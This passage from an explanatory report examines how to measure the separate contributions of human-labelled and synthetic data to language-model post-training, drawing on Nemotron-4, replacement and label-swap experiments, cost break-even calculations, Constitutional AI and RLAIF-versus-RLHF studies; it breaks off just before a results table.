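Without the missing scores, one might try to divide the gain in proportion to the data. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) is a good test of this method because it gives both the proportions and the role of each input. NVIDIA states that over 98% of the data for SFT and preference training was synthetic, and its other figures are consistent with this. It used about 800,000 examples for an SFT stage on code, 200,000 for general SFT, and sets of 160,000 and 300,000 for preference training. If the sets do not overlap, they total 1.46 million examples, and the roughly 20,000 with human annotation make up 1.4% of them.

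Half of those 20,000 were SFT examples, and the other half were the HelpSteer2 preference data. NVIDIA used the HelpSteer2 labels directly in preference training, and also to train a reward model that scores an answer's helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. This reward model then did several jobs in the synthetic pipeline:

- It scored synthetic conversations, and NVIDIA discarded those below a threshold before SFT.
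- In later versions of the preference data, it decided which of two answers was better, unless a known solution or a program could settle the matter.
- For DPO, it picked out the pairs in which the preferred answer was good as well as better.
- In the final rounds of preference training, its scores told the algorithm how much better the preferred answer was.

Through the reward model, 10,000 human-labelled examples influenced hundreds of thousands of machine-written ones. Dividing the gain in proportion to data volume would attribute nearly all of that influence to automation. The 98% figure also evidently includes examples that people partly supplied. For example, some prompts came from real users' conversations with chatbots, and some mathematics problems came from existing datasets whose reference answers determined which of the model's answers was right.

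The biologist Richard Lewontin described the underlying mistake in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a 1974 essay on genes and environment (reprinted as Lewontin, 2006). If two men lay bricks for a wall, we can fairly compare their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, Lewontin considers it absurd to compare their contributions by the volumes of mortar and brick. Counting examples works for post-training only if all the examples do the same job, equally well, and without affecting one another's value. A label that trains a filter and a conversation that passes through the filter do different jobs.

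It would be just as wrong to credit the human labels with most of Nemotron's quality. The best evidence for their value comes from comparing two judges. In early rounds NVIDIA used an LLM to choose between answers, but on pairs that are hard to tell apart it was right only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The reward model was right 87% of the time, so NVIDIA switched to it. But the reward model's lead would shrink from 33 points to about 6 against Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 81% on the same kind of pairs in NVIDIA's report. NVIDIA also attributes the reward model's accuracy partly to its strong base model.

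A judge's accuracy is not the score of the model that learns from it. Measuring what the human-trained reward model contributed would require training a second Nemotron with an LLM judge or some other replacement throughout and comparing the finished models, a comparison NVIDIA's report does not include.

### Differences between versions

Another common shortcut is to compare a model with its predecessor. Suppose a company announces that it has doubled its spending on human experts, and its next model scores 6 points higher. This comparison cannot establish that the experts caused the gain, because both models received human and automated input. Both scores are versions of Y(1,1), and neither shows what would have happened without the experts.

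Nemotron's post-training data and base model improved at the same time, because NVIDIA prepared the data while it was still pretraining the model. In the first round, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, a model from Mistral, generated data to train an unfinished version of the base model. The resulting assistant then generated better data, which NVIDIA used to train a later, stronger version of the base model. NVIDIA says that improving either the data or the base model while keeping the other fixed gave a stronger assistant. Comparing the assistants from successive rounds would mix the two improvements. Separating them requires scores for the old base with the new data and the new base with the old data, which are again the two that are missing.

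Outsiders often cannot be sure that post-training caused a commercial chatbot's gain at all. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes two obstacles. The "versioning problem" is that a company may change a model without changing its name. For example, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed so much from March to June 2023 that results on one test of recognising prime numbers shifted by as much as 60%. The "credit assignment problem" is that users see the output of a whole product, which may include a hidden system prompt (standing instructions from the company), filters, web search or other tools. A new search tool could raise a score with no change in post-training.

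Downloadable models solve part of this problem, because researchers can keep a fixed copy and run it without the surrounding product. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that this is enough to compare two models reliably. Identifying which training data caused the difference is harder, and a download usually does not include models trained on other data.

### Gains at each stage

Scores after each stage look more like a proper division, since the gains add up to the total. They are also more useful than version differences, because they supply an extra score. But they measure the gains for only one order of adding the inputs. In case A, a developer that adds the human input first will report gains of 8 points for people and 6 for machines, while one that adds it second will report 2 for people and 12 for machines. In case B, the human input shows a gain of 0 when it is added first, although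 removing it from the finished recipe would lower the score by 12 points.

Nemotron's stages followed a fixed order. The table shows selected scores (HumanEval tests coding, and the IF-Eval figures are the percentage of prompts for which the model followed every instruction):

| After | MT-Bench | HumanEval | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on code | 6.79 | 70.7 | 46.4 |
| General SFT | 7.99 | 66.5 | 61.4 |
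| DPO | 7.90 | 67.1 | 61.7 |
| First round of RPO | 8.21 | 70.7 | 78.2 |
| Third round of RPO | 8.22 | 73.2 | 79.9 |

Reward-aware preference optimization (RPO) is NVIDIA's variant of DPO that takes into account how much two answers' scores differ. On IF-Eval, DPO appears to have added 0.3 points and the first round of RPO 16.5 points. But RPO started from the DPO-trained model and used a larger preference dataset. Without a run that went straight from SFT to RPO, we cannot tell whether DPO was nearly useless or prepared the model for RPO.

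The stages also do not separate human input from automated input. The human-trained reward model helped select data for general SFT, DPO and RPO. No row of the table marks where human input entered, so even a perfect account of each stage's contribution would not give the human contribution. DeepSeek's stage scores for R1 have the same limitation.

Experiments confirm that a stage's immediate gain can be a poor guide to its effect on the final model. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters, first with SFT and then with RLVR, and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. In one set of runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after reinforcement learning. With Mistral-NeMo 12B, repeating the SFT data for up to four passes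 kept raising the score after SFT, but the final score stopped improving after two.

In Kang and colleagues' results for Qwen3 4B, repeated SFT raised the model's score well above that of the base model, but its score after reinforcement learning fell. A stage-by-stage report would show a large gain from SFT, while an ablation could show that the finished model was better without it. They also point out that when the final score is disappointing, developers find it hard to tell whether the reinforcement learning or the SFT before it was at fault.

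*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a larger model, Mistral-Small-24B. The more SFT steps the model had taken on a general dataset, the worse it performed after reinforcement learning, and it performed best with no SFT. The reinforcement learning lasted at most 100 iterations, so longer training might have changed the ranking. Neither experiment compared human with automated input, and in the work by Kang and colleagues, other models had written the SFT solutions. But both experiments show that training stages interact, so the gain at one stage is not a reliable measure of human or automated input.

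Contributions can also change during a single stage. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes a small arithmetic experiment in which the researchers measured the result of every combination of eight groups of training examples. For the hardest problems, those with five operations, examples with three and four operations contributed most of their benefit early. Examples with five operations became dominant later, and some interactions between groups changed sign during training. A language model is far more complicated, but the experiment shows that each group's measured contribution can depend on when training stops, even when every combination is measured.

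### Can other evidence replace the missing runs?

Researchers can sometimes replace an ablation with existing knowledge of how post-training works or with comparisons between published models. This evidence must supply the score that the missing ablation would have measured, and using it that way requires assumptions.

Researchers can skip the experiment when background knowledge leaves little doubt about the score. Suppose the human input consists of a company's unpublished refund rules, and the test asks about those rules. A model that has never seen them can only guess, so Y(0,1) must be close to Y(0,0), and dropping the human input would eliminate nearly the whole gain. But for general skills such as mathematics or writing, the automated input may teach much of the same material as the human input, and background knowledge is not enough to determine how much.

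An ablation on an earlier or smaller model can also supply the missing score if the effect carries over. Carry-over is most believable when the effect has stayed about the same across several base models and sizes, with a similar recipe and the same comparator. A result from one model is not enough to safely assume it. When Kang and colleagues gave Mistral and Qwen3 models the same post-training, more SFT examples raised Mistral's final score but made no difference to Qwen3's.

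Comparing similar models works if they differ in the input of interest and in nothing else that affects the score. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a study of mathematical ability across languages, estimates the effect of model size this way, by comparing models within a family that share an architecture, a pretraining mixture and a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). Developers create such families because users need models of different sizes. A family whose members differed only in how much human input they received would be equally informative, but it would in effect be an ablation that the developer had already run.

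If the models differ in many ways, researchers can try to adjust for the differences statistically. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, collected data on 92 open base models, from 11 million to 110 billion parameters, and predicted their scores on 12 benchmarks. The predictions improved by 3% to 28% when they included details of architecture and data as well as model size and number of training tokens. Among other patterns, they found a trade-off between language and coding tasks when code made up 15% to 25% of pretraining data.

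Liu and colleagues describe their findings as associations, and they excluded models with any post-training. Applying the method to human input would require three further conditions:

1. **Researchers know how much human input each model received.** As the previous section showed, developers rarely publish this. Liu and colleagues partly got around missing data by having models generate text freely and classifying the results, which gave a good estimate of how much web text a model had seen. A preference label contributes no text of its own, so this would be much harder for human judgements.
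2. **Human and automated input vary separately.** A rich developer may buy more of both. If every model has either much of both or little of both, then even a thousand models supply only more examples of Y(1,1) and Y(0,0).
3. **No other cause varies along with human input.** Developers that hire many experts may also have better base models, more computing power and more experienced staff. Researchers would need to measure these and adjust for them correctly.

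Even a correct statistical result might hold only for the models in the sample. Lewontin made this point about genes and environment, arguing that the share of variation attributed to each depends on the mix of both in the population. If nearly every developer used the same amount of human input, that input would explain almost none of the differences between their models, even if every model would be much worse without it.

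A developer can also estimate contributions while training a single model. Computing exact Shapley values for K sources of data would require training 2^K − 1 models, according to *ShapleyLaw* (2026), a study of multilingual pretraining. Two sources would require three models, and ten would require 1,023. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) avoids the extra runs by using gradients, which show how each example would change the model. At each training step, the method credits an example if that change would also reduce the model's errors on validation examples. It then adds up the credit over the whole run.

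This method is useful for finding which data helped a particular model learn, but it relies on approximations. In its simplest, linear form, it assumes that examples do not interact within a training step. It also covers only the training run that took place. Removing a source would have changed what the model learned from the remaining data, and the gradients from the original run do not show what score the model would then have reached.

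For a recipe like Nemotron's, the method would also miss much of the human work. The conversations that the human-trained reward model rejected have no gradients because they never entered training, and the method would credit the accepted ones to the synthetic data.

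## Experiments that replace human examples with synthetic ones

The most direct way to obtain a missing score is to train the model again with synthetic examples in place of the human ones. The number of synthetic examples depends on what researchers want to compare. If they use as many synthetic examples as human ones, they learn whether a human example improves the model more than a synthetic one. If they spend the same amount of money on each source, they learn which one a developer should buy. They can also match the computing used for training, which matters to a developer with limited hardware.

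These choices lead to very different amounts of synthetic data. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate that a human-labelled preference pair costs about $1.30 and a synthetic one about one cent. By their count, examples in HelpSteer3, the Nvidia dataset described earlier, average 1,052 tokens, while their own synthetic conversations average about 180. From these figures we can work out how much synthetic data to compare with 10,000 HelpSteer3 pairs:

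| Held fixed | Synthetic pairs |
|---|---|
| Number of examples | 10,000 |
| Training compute | about 58,000 |
| Money | about 1.27 million |

In the middle row, the number of tokens approximates training compute, as it does in *Optimsyn* (2026) for models trained with identical settings. This measure excludes the compute needed to write the synthetic examples. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (2024) instead holds that compute constant, and notes that a 9-billion-parameter model can write three solutions with the compute a 27-billion-parameter model needs to write one.

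### The same number of examples

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, replaced increasing shares of human training examples with synthetic ones while keeping the total number fixed. They used four fact-checking datasets, in which a model decides whether a text supports a claim, and four datasets of questions about a passage. For each human example, they gave GPT-3.5 the same passage and had it write a new claim, or a new question and answer. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each mixture and tested it on human-written examples.

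The table shows their BLEU scores for question answering. BLEU measures how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference answer, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Dataset | All human | 90% synthetic | All synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 47.9 | 44.5 | 18.2 |
| FairyTaleQA | 39.3 | 38.1 | 30.1 |
| QAConv | 35.1 | 34.8 | 30.2 |
| ROPES | 67.0 | 71.0 | 62.1 |

Replacing the first 90% of the human examples with synthetic ones lowered scores only slightly, and the score on ROPES rose. Scores fell by 5 to 26 points when the last 10% were replaced too. The pattern was mostly the same on the fact-checking datasets.

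Ashok and May then looked more closely at the last few percent, using 5,000 training examples in total for all but the smallest dataset. Replacing 125 synthetic examples with human ones improved the model in every run. For question answering, the average gain ranged from 2 points on QAConv to 19 on CoQA. The CoQA figure is less certain than the others because in two of the three runs the model did much worse with 250 human examples than with 125. With only 1,000 examples in total, a few human ones did not always help.

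The trend held when Ashok and May trained fact-checking models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and when they generated the data with GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All these generators are now old, so the results may not hold for current ones.

The steep final drop may also depend on whether the test comes from the same dataset as the training data. Ashok and May trained models on two fact-checking datasets and tested them on a third. Accuracy on the FEVER dataset fell from 83% to 76% as the synthetic share of the training data rose from zero to 100%. The decline was gradual, and going from 75% to 100% synthetic lowered accuracy by at most three points. Human examples were therefore better in general, but the first few were unusually valuable only when the test came from the same dataset. One explanation is that a few examples are enough to show the model how that dataset's annotators wrote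 their claims and answers.

Even the fully synthetic data depended on human examples. Each time GPT-3.5 wrote an example, its prompt included three drawn at random from the human training set, so writing 5,000 synthetic examples would involve 15,000 draws. For fact-checking, Ashok and May also told GPT-3.5 whether to write a true or a false claim, because otherwise about 90% of its claims were true. The experiment therefore measures what human examples add as direct training data when the generator has already used them in its prompts. A developer with no human examples might get worse synthetic data and lose more performance by training on it. However, Ashok and May found similar trends when they used the same three examples in every prompt, so the generator may need only a few.

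*Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) found a similar advantage for human data when training models to classify text in several languages. Human and synthetic examples worked about equally well up to 100 examples. Beyond that, adding human examples kept improving the model, while performance with synthetic examples began to level off. The researchers had taken no steps to make the synthetic examples diverse, which may explain part of the difference.

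*Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) reports large gains from replacing existing training sets with synthetic ones of the same size. In many cases, replacing only the answers was enough. The likely reasons are better formatting and written-out reasoning, which many original answers may have lacked. A fairer test of whether authorship matters would compare the synthetic answers with human answers that also include reasoning, although these would cost more.

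A replacement experiment can also change just one part of each example. Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025), in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, took prompts from real conversations with chatbots and had open models answer them. They compared the result with Magpie, a family of datasets in which models wrote the prompts as well. In two of the comparisons, the same model answered both sets of prompts. The table gives MT-Bench scores for Llama 3.1 8B after training:

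| Answering model | Number of examples | Model-written prompts | Human-written prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49,052 | 5.61 | 6.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 200,000 | 5.82 | 6.50 |

Ma and colleagues attribute these gaps entirely to the prompts. But to match Magpie's size, they had a model rate about 453,000 answers and kept the best 11% for the first comparison and the best 44% for the second. Magpie's creators also filtered their data, though not necessarily as strictly. Selection could explain part of the gaps. Using a random sample of the human prompts would have tested this.

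### Break-even prices

A fixed-number comparison can still help with decisions about money, if it shows how many synthetic examples would have the same effect as a given number of human ones. Ashok and May estimated this for four datasets. They trained models on synthetic sets of increasing size and fitted a curve to the scores:

$$y = a_0 + a_1 \log(x)$$

Here x is the number of synthetic examples and y is the score. The researchers then added 200 human examples to a synthetic set, measured the new score, and used the curve to find how many synthetic examples alone would produce the same score.

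On the fact-checking dataset WANLI, the median estimate was 16,905 additional synthetic examples. Let p_h be the price of a human example and p_s the price of a synthetic one. The two options cost the same when

$$200\,p_h = 16{,}905\,p_s, \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{p_h}{p_s} \approx 85$$

The 200 human examples are the better purchase if a human example costs less than 85 times as much as a synthetic one. Ashok and May appear to reverse this ratio when they write that human annotation is more cost-effective if a synthetic example costs over 73 times as much as a human one. (Their counts also give a figure closer to 85 than to 73.)

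The same calculation for all four datasets gives:

| Dataset | Synthetic examples equal to 200 human ones (median) | Break-even price ratio | Range for the middle half of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 237 | 1.2 | below 0 to 35 |
| ROPES | 6,006 | 30 | 18 to 110 |
| WANLI | 16,905 | 85 | 49 to 115 |
| FairyTaleQA | 36,901 | 185 | 76 to 4,066 |

At the prices Banerjee and colleagues use, a human example costs about 127 times as much as a synthetic one. If those prices applied here, then going by the medians, the human examples would be worth buying for FairyTaleQA but not for the other three datasets. This is only an illustration, because their prices are for preference pairs.

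The ranges are wide partly because of the method. On a logarithmic curve, each additional point requires multiplying the amount of data. If doubling the synthetic data adds half a point, matching a gain of 2 points takes 16 times as much data, and a gain of 3 points takes 64 times as much. A small error in the measured score therefore becomes a large error in the count. Ashok and May warn against reading the largest figures literally, and suggest that human data may sometimes allow scores that synthetic data alone cannot reach.

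GPT-3 wrote the first versions of WANLI's examples, and crowdworkers then revised and labelled them. WANLI's break-even ratio of 85 therefore applies to machine-written text that people had checked, which may be cheaper to produce than text that people write from scratch. The ratio also covers only the first 200 such examples, and each of the next 10,000 would probably be worth less.

### The same amount of money

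Banerjee and colleagues compared the two sources at equal cost. They trained Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B for two tasks, helpful conversation and summarising Reddit posts. Each model went through SFT on the preferred answers and then DPO on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, using LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights instead of the whole model. They measured the win rate, the share of 2,048 test prompts on which an LLM judge preferred the model's answer to a reference answer.

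Banerjee and colleagues based their price for human examples on an earlier project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 examples, or $1.30 to $1.55 each. They used $1.30, which is probably too low for HelpSteer3 because it used several annotators for each pair. They found that prices from $1.00 to $1.60 made little difference to their conclusions, but they did not test prices as high as $10, which Lambert gives for some human labels.

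For the synthetic helpfulness data, an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model wrote conversations in the role of many invented people, then wrote two candidate answers at the end of each conversation. Qwen3 32B judged each pair of answers 32 times, and the majority decided the label. Writing the conversations cost about $16 and judging them about $1,053, for some 105,000 usable pairs. Repeated judging therefore accounted for nearly all of the price of one cent per pair. With a single judgement per pair, the price would fall to about a twentieth of a cent, and a human pair would cost nearly 3,000 times as much as a synthetic one instead of 127 times. The labels would be only slightly noisier, because on average 92% of the votes agreed with the majority.

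Equal budgets bought very unequal amounts of data:

| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested |

Most of the helpfulness gain from synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars of spending. After that, the win rate levelled off for Llama and Qwen and fell for Olmo, from 88% to 79% at $1,000. The models trained on HelpSteer3 stayed close to their untrained win rates up to $1,000. With $13,000 of human data, Llama and Qwen did better than with any amount of synthetic data tested, but Olmo did not.

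For two of the models, human data therefore overtakes synthetic data at a budget somewhere between $1,000 and $13,000. Banerjee and colleagues trained no helpfulness models on human data between those budgets, so the crossover could be near either end.

Human data did worse than synthetic data on summarization. Even with 10,000 human-labelled pairs from TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries, all three models stayed below their best results with synthetic data. Llama reached a win rate of 59%, compared with 72% when trained on synthetic data. Small amounts of human data also made Qwen worse. It won 41% of comparisons before training, 20% after training on 230 human pairs, and 53% after training on 12,000. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small training set can damage a skill the model already has, and that improving the skill takes more data.

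The experiment also allows a rough comparison at equal dataset size, because $13,000 buys about 10,000 human pairs and $100 buys about 10,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs. For Llama and Qwen, 10,000 HelpSteer3 pairs beat the best synthetic result, and therefore also the result with 9,800 synthetic pairs. Human data was better per example on this task, but it was too expensive to win at equal cost.

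For summarization, roughly 10,000 to 20,000 synthetic pairs cost a few hundred dollars, and Qwen did better with them than with 12,000 human pairs. The low price of synthetic data therefore does not fully explain its advantage on this task.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the human labels, because the prompts and answers changed too. Several models wrote the answers in HelpSteer3, while a single 8-billion-parameter model wrote all the synthetic ones, so HelpSteer3's higher scores at $13,000 may partly reflect better machine-written answers. To measure that effect, researchers have to keep the prompts and answers the same and change only who judges them.

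The price of the synthetic data also excludes earlier human work that it relied on. For example, Tülu 3's training mixture included real users' prompts, and Banerjee and colleagues showed the generator a conversation from a human-labelled Anthropic dataset as a guide to format and length. A developer that can download the models for free can reasonably exclude these costs, but an estimate of what synthetic data would cost if nobody had done the earlier work should include them.

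Banerjee and colleagues trained each model twice for every budget and source, with different samples of data, and both runs gave the same ranking of sources. Two runs can reveal a very unstable result but are too few to estimate chance variation precisely. The win rates depend on an LLM judge, which can introduce bias. Banerjee and colleagues caution that a stronger generator might raise the best performance achievable with synthetic data, and that results might differ for larger models or with full training instead of LoRA.

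### Small supplements and mixed budgets

Ashok and May found that adding a few human examples to synthetic data helped, while Banerjee and colleagues found no benefit from combining the two sources. Banerjee and colleagues divided $13,000 between the sources and spent 95% to 99% of it on human data. For nearly every model and task, training on the mixture gave a lower average win rate than training on the better source alone. On summarization, Llama won 52% to 56% of comparisons when trained on mixtures, less than when trained on either source alone.

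These results are compatible because the experiments tested very different mixtures. For helpfulness, a 95/5 split buys 9,500 human pairs and about 64,000 synthetic ones, while a 99/1 split buys 9,900 human pairs and about 13,000 synthetic ones. Human pairs made up 13% to 44% of the examples in these mixtures, compared with 2.5% in the experiment with 125 human examples.

The studies also used different baselines. Ashok and May compared their mixture with purely synthetic data, while Banerjee and colleagues compared theirs with the better of the two pure sources. Most of Ashok and May's question-answering mixtures would also have failed that test, since they rarely did much better than purely human data. Banerjee and colleagues also compared each mixture with the best of five synthetic budgets, which is slightly harder to beat than a single run.

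Banerjee and colleagues advise practitioners to commit to one source. Their results support this for money split in these proportions, but not for small supplements. In a test more useful to many developers, researchers would train a model on $400 of synthetic data, about 39,000 pairs, and find where it still does badly. They would then compare spending about $160 on 125 human pairs aimed at those weaknesses with spending the same amount on more synthetic data. Ashok and May's human examples were not targeted in this way, and their main generator was GPT-3.5. Banerjee and colleagues list small amounts of targeted human data as a question for future work.

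Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, come closer to testing a small supplement of human data. In their method, R-Few, one model writes questions and another tries to answer them. The question-writing model earns the highest reward when the answering model succeeds about half the time. R-Few also uses a small set of existing questions and answers from WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 examples mined from the web. Yu and colleagues describe this small set as human-labelled. The question-writing model's prompt includes up to five of these examples, and the answering model trains on them directly.

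The table gives average scores over nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning:

| Training | Existing examples used | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few (1%) | about 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few (5%) | about 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

R-Few improved on R-Zero, an earlier method without human examples, but the gain reflects both the examples and changes to the training method, such as selecting questions of medium difficulty for the answering model. Increasing the human examples from 1% to 5% gives a cleaner comparison because the method stays the same. The increase added 0.8 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one.

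On the larger model, R-Few with 5% of the data slightly outscored General-Reasoner, which used all of it. On the smaller model, R-Few scored 3.6 points lower. Yu and colleagues conclude that larger models gain more from this kind of guidance, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. The results suggest that a few thousand human examples can help a modern system that writes its own questions, but they do not show whether people should choose or write those examples to address particular weaknesses.

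### Different human sources and different generators

Results also depend on which human and synthetic data researchers compare. Banerjee and colleagues tested a second source of human preferences for helpfulness, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP). Its answers are Reddit comments, and one comment counts as better than another if it was written later but received a higher score. Training on SHP lowered all three models' win rates below their starting levels, whereas training on HelpSteer3 raised them as the budget grew.

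People both wrote and judged SHP's answers, whereas models wrote HelpSteer3's, so the dataset with more human input did worse here. Banerjee and colleagues point out that humour and visibility also raise Reddit scores, and that forum comments differ from an assistant's answers. They tried using only four question-and-answer forums, keeping only pairs with clear score differences, and taking at most one pair from each post, but these measures together did not close the gap. A third human dataset, from Anthropic, did worse than HelpSteer3 even though its examples came from the same source as the test prompts.

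Synthetic data varies just as much with the model that writes it. Feuer and Hegde (2025), in *WILDCHAT-50M*, had more than 50 open models answer the same prompts from real users. For one experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B six times, each time on 250,000 conversations from a different model. Four of the six results were:

| Model that wrote the answers | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
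| Qwen2.5 72B | 41.0 | 6.86 | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9 | 6.23 | 34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 21.1 | 6.26 | 38 |
| Command R+ 104B | 13.4 | 6.05 | 28 |

The choice of teacher model changed the student's AlpacaEval score by nearly 28 points, with the same prompts and number of conversations. The largest teacher, Command R+, produced the worst student on that test, and on three of nine benchmarks the best teacher had fewer than 10 billion parameters. Feuer and Hegde also used six benchmarks to compare students trained on data from Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B. The teacher that scored higher on a benchmark produced the higher-scoring student only half the time, no better than chance. Developers therefore can't reliably choose a teacher by its size or its own scores, and have to train a model on its data to see how good the data is.

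Mixing answers from several models did not help either. The mixture scored about as well as one would expect from averaging its parts.

The experiment by Ma and colleagues illustrates how fast generators improve. Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.15 on MT-Bench when trained on human prompts and the best of the original answers that chatbots gave in 2023. The score rose to 6.82 when Llama 3.1 405B wrote new answers to these prompts. The 2.67-point gain is about four times the score gaps between human-written and model-written prompts. A study that compares human data with a single generator can therefore become outdated when a better generator appears, even if its measurements were correct.

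### Larger models and software tasks

Most of these experiments trained models of about 8 billion parameters, but Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, also trained one of 70 billion. They used Dolly, a dataset of about 15,000 questions with human-written answers, and had other models write new answers to the same questions. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, both already post-trained, on either the human or the synthetic answers. Both sets had the same number of examples, but the synthetic answers were about three times as long on average, so training on them took more compute.

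Schaffelder and Gatt used perplexity to measure how predictable the models' writing became. Perplexity is higher when a text is harder for a model to predict. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The original 70-billion-parameter model assigned its own answers an average perplexity of 1.20. Training on human answers raised this figure to 2.41, while training on synthetic answers from a single model left it between 1.15 and 1.27. Training on synthetic answers from several models raised it to between 1.26 and 1.42.

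Human answers moved both the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models furthest from their usual way of writing. A developer that wants varied prose may value this, but higher perplexity does not make an answer more accurate or useful. The results extend the comparison to a larger model but do not show which data would make it better at solving tasks.

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) replaced human software engineering tasks rather than human answers. They trained two versions of Meta's 32-billion-parameter Code World Model, starting from before its reinforcement learning stage. One learned to fix problems described by people, with tests and commands that people had written or selected. The other created its own bugs and then tried to fix them. Both versions used the same software projects and training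 settings.

For each bug, the model wrote a change that broke the code and another that weakened the existing tests to hide the problem. A program checked that the bug was real. The reward for creating a bug depended on s, the share of attempts that fixed it:

$$r = 1 - 1.8s \quad \text{for } 0 < s < 1$$

The model received a reward of 0.775 for creating a bug if one in eight attempts to fix it succeeded. The reward was −0.8 if every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, and −1 if the bug did not pass the checks. This encouraged the model to create difficult bugs that it could still sometimes fix.

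Training on bugs the model made itself raised its score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two tests of fixing problems in real software. It also did better than training on the human tasks throughout the run, even though the benchmarks and the human tasks describe problems in ordinary language and the model's own tasks did not.

The advantage may come partly from tasks that change as the model improves, rather than from who wrote them. When Wei and colleagues trained the model only on bugs created earlier in self-play, it did worse than when it kept creating new ones. The human tasks in the comparison were a fixed set. Human experts could also write new tasks to match the model's current level, although this would be slow and expensive.

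The self-play version also relied on human work, although Wei and colleagues showed that it could do without human problem descriptions and selected test suites. People had written the software that the model broke, and the tests that revealed the bugs had to come from the original projects. The model also used records of past changes to find realistic ways of breaking the code.

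## Experiments that change only who makes the judgement

To isolate the value of human judgement, researchers can keep the prompts and answers of a preference dataset and replace only the labels. A clean version of this label swap has four steps:

1. Take a set of prompts and have a model write two answers to each.
2. Make two copies of the set. People label one copy and a model labels the other, under the same instructions.
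3. Train the same starting model on each copy, with the same method and settings.
4. Have people compare the two trained models' answers to new prompts, without knowing which model wrote which answer.

The result is the contribution of human labels when the comparator is the same number of AI labels.

Small differences in how people and the model label answers can spoil the second step. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that separate ratings of two answers disagreed with a direct ranking of them in 60% of comparisons, for both people and models. So if people ranked the answers and the model rated them, the two copies could differ greatly even if people and the model had the same preferences. The order of the answers matters too. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), agreement between AI and human labels rose from 63% to 69% when the answer that people had chosen moved from first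 place to second. Researchers can reduce this effect by asking the model twice, with the order reversed, and averaging the results.

If every label is a simple choice, the two copies differ only on pairs where the person and the model disagree. With 10,000 pairs and 78% agreement, that is 2,200 pairs, and the two trained models get the same labels on the other 7,800.

### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) as a partial replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The Anthropic team wanted to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harmfulness.

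Bai and colleagues began with an assistant already trained on human labels to be helpful. It answered prompts that crowdworkers had written to provoke harmful behaviour. It then criticised and revised each answer according to one of about ten written principles, and could repeat this step several times. The researchers trained a model on the revised answers. This model wrote new pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and a model chose the better answer in each pair according to a principle. The researchers then trained one reward model on these AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness, and used it for reinforcement learning.

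Crowdworkers then compared the new assistant with two assistants trained only on human labels, one for helpfulness and one for both helpfulness and harmlessness. At 52 billion parameters, the new assistant was less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. This is good evidence that the whole method worked, but the assistants differed in more than the source of their labels, because only the new one had learned from revised answers. Its helpfulness labels also came from people, so its overall quality is weak evidence of what AI labels could do alone.

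The standard of judgement had also changed. In Anthropic's earlier project, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the assistant had learned to be evasive. For the new comparison, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which penalised the behaviour that crowdworkers had previously rewarded. New human labels collected under these instructions might have closed part of the gap.

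### The first direct comparison

Nine months later, Lee, Phatale and colleagues came much closer to changing only the judge in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They took existing human-labelled pairs for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts (92,000 pairs), helpful conversation and harmless conversation (over 40,000 pairs each). They then had PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, label the same pairs again. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and used each to train a copy of PaLM 2 Extra-Small, the smallest model in the family. Three people assessed each set of answers, for about 2,000 test inputs in total.

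The table gives the share of comparisons won by the first model named. The figures in brackets are estimates for answers of equal length.

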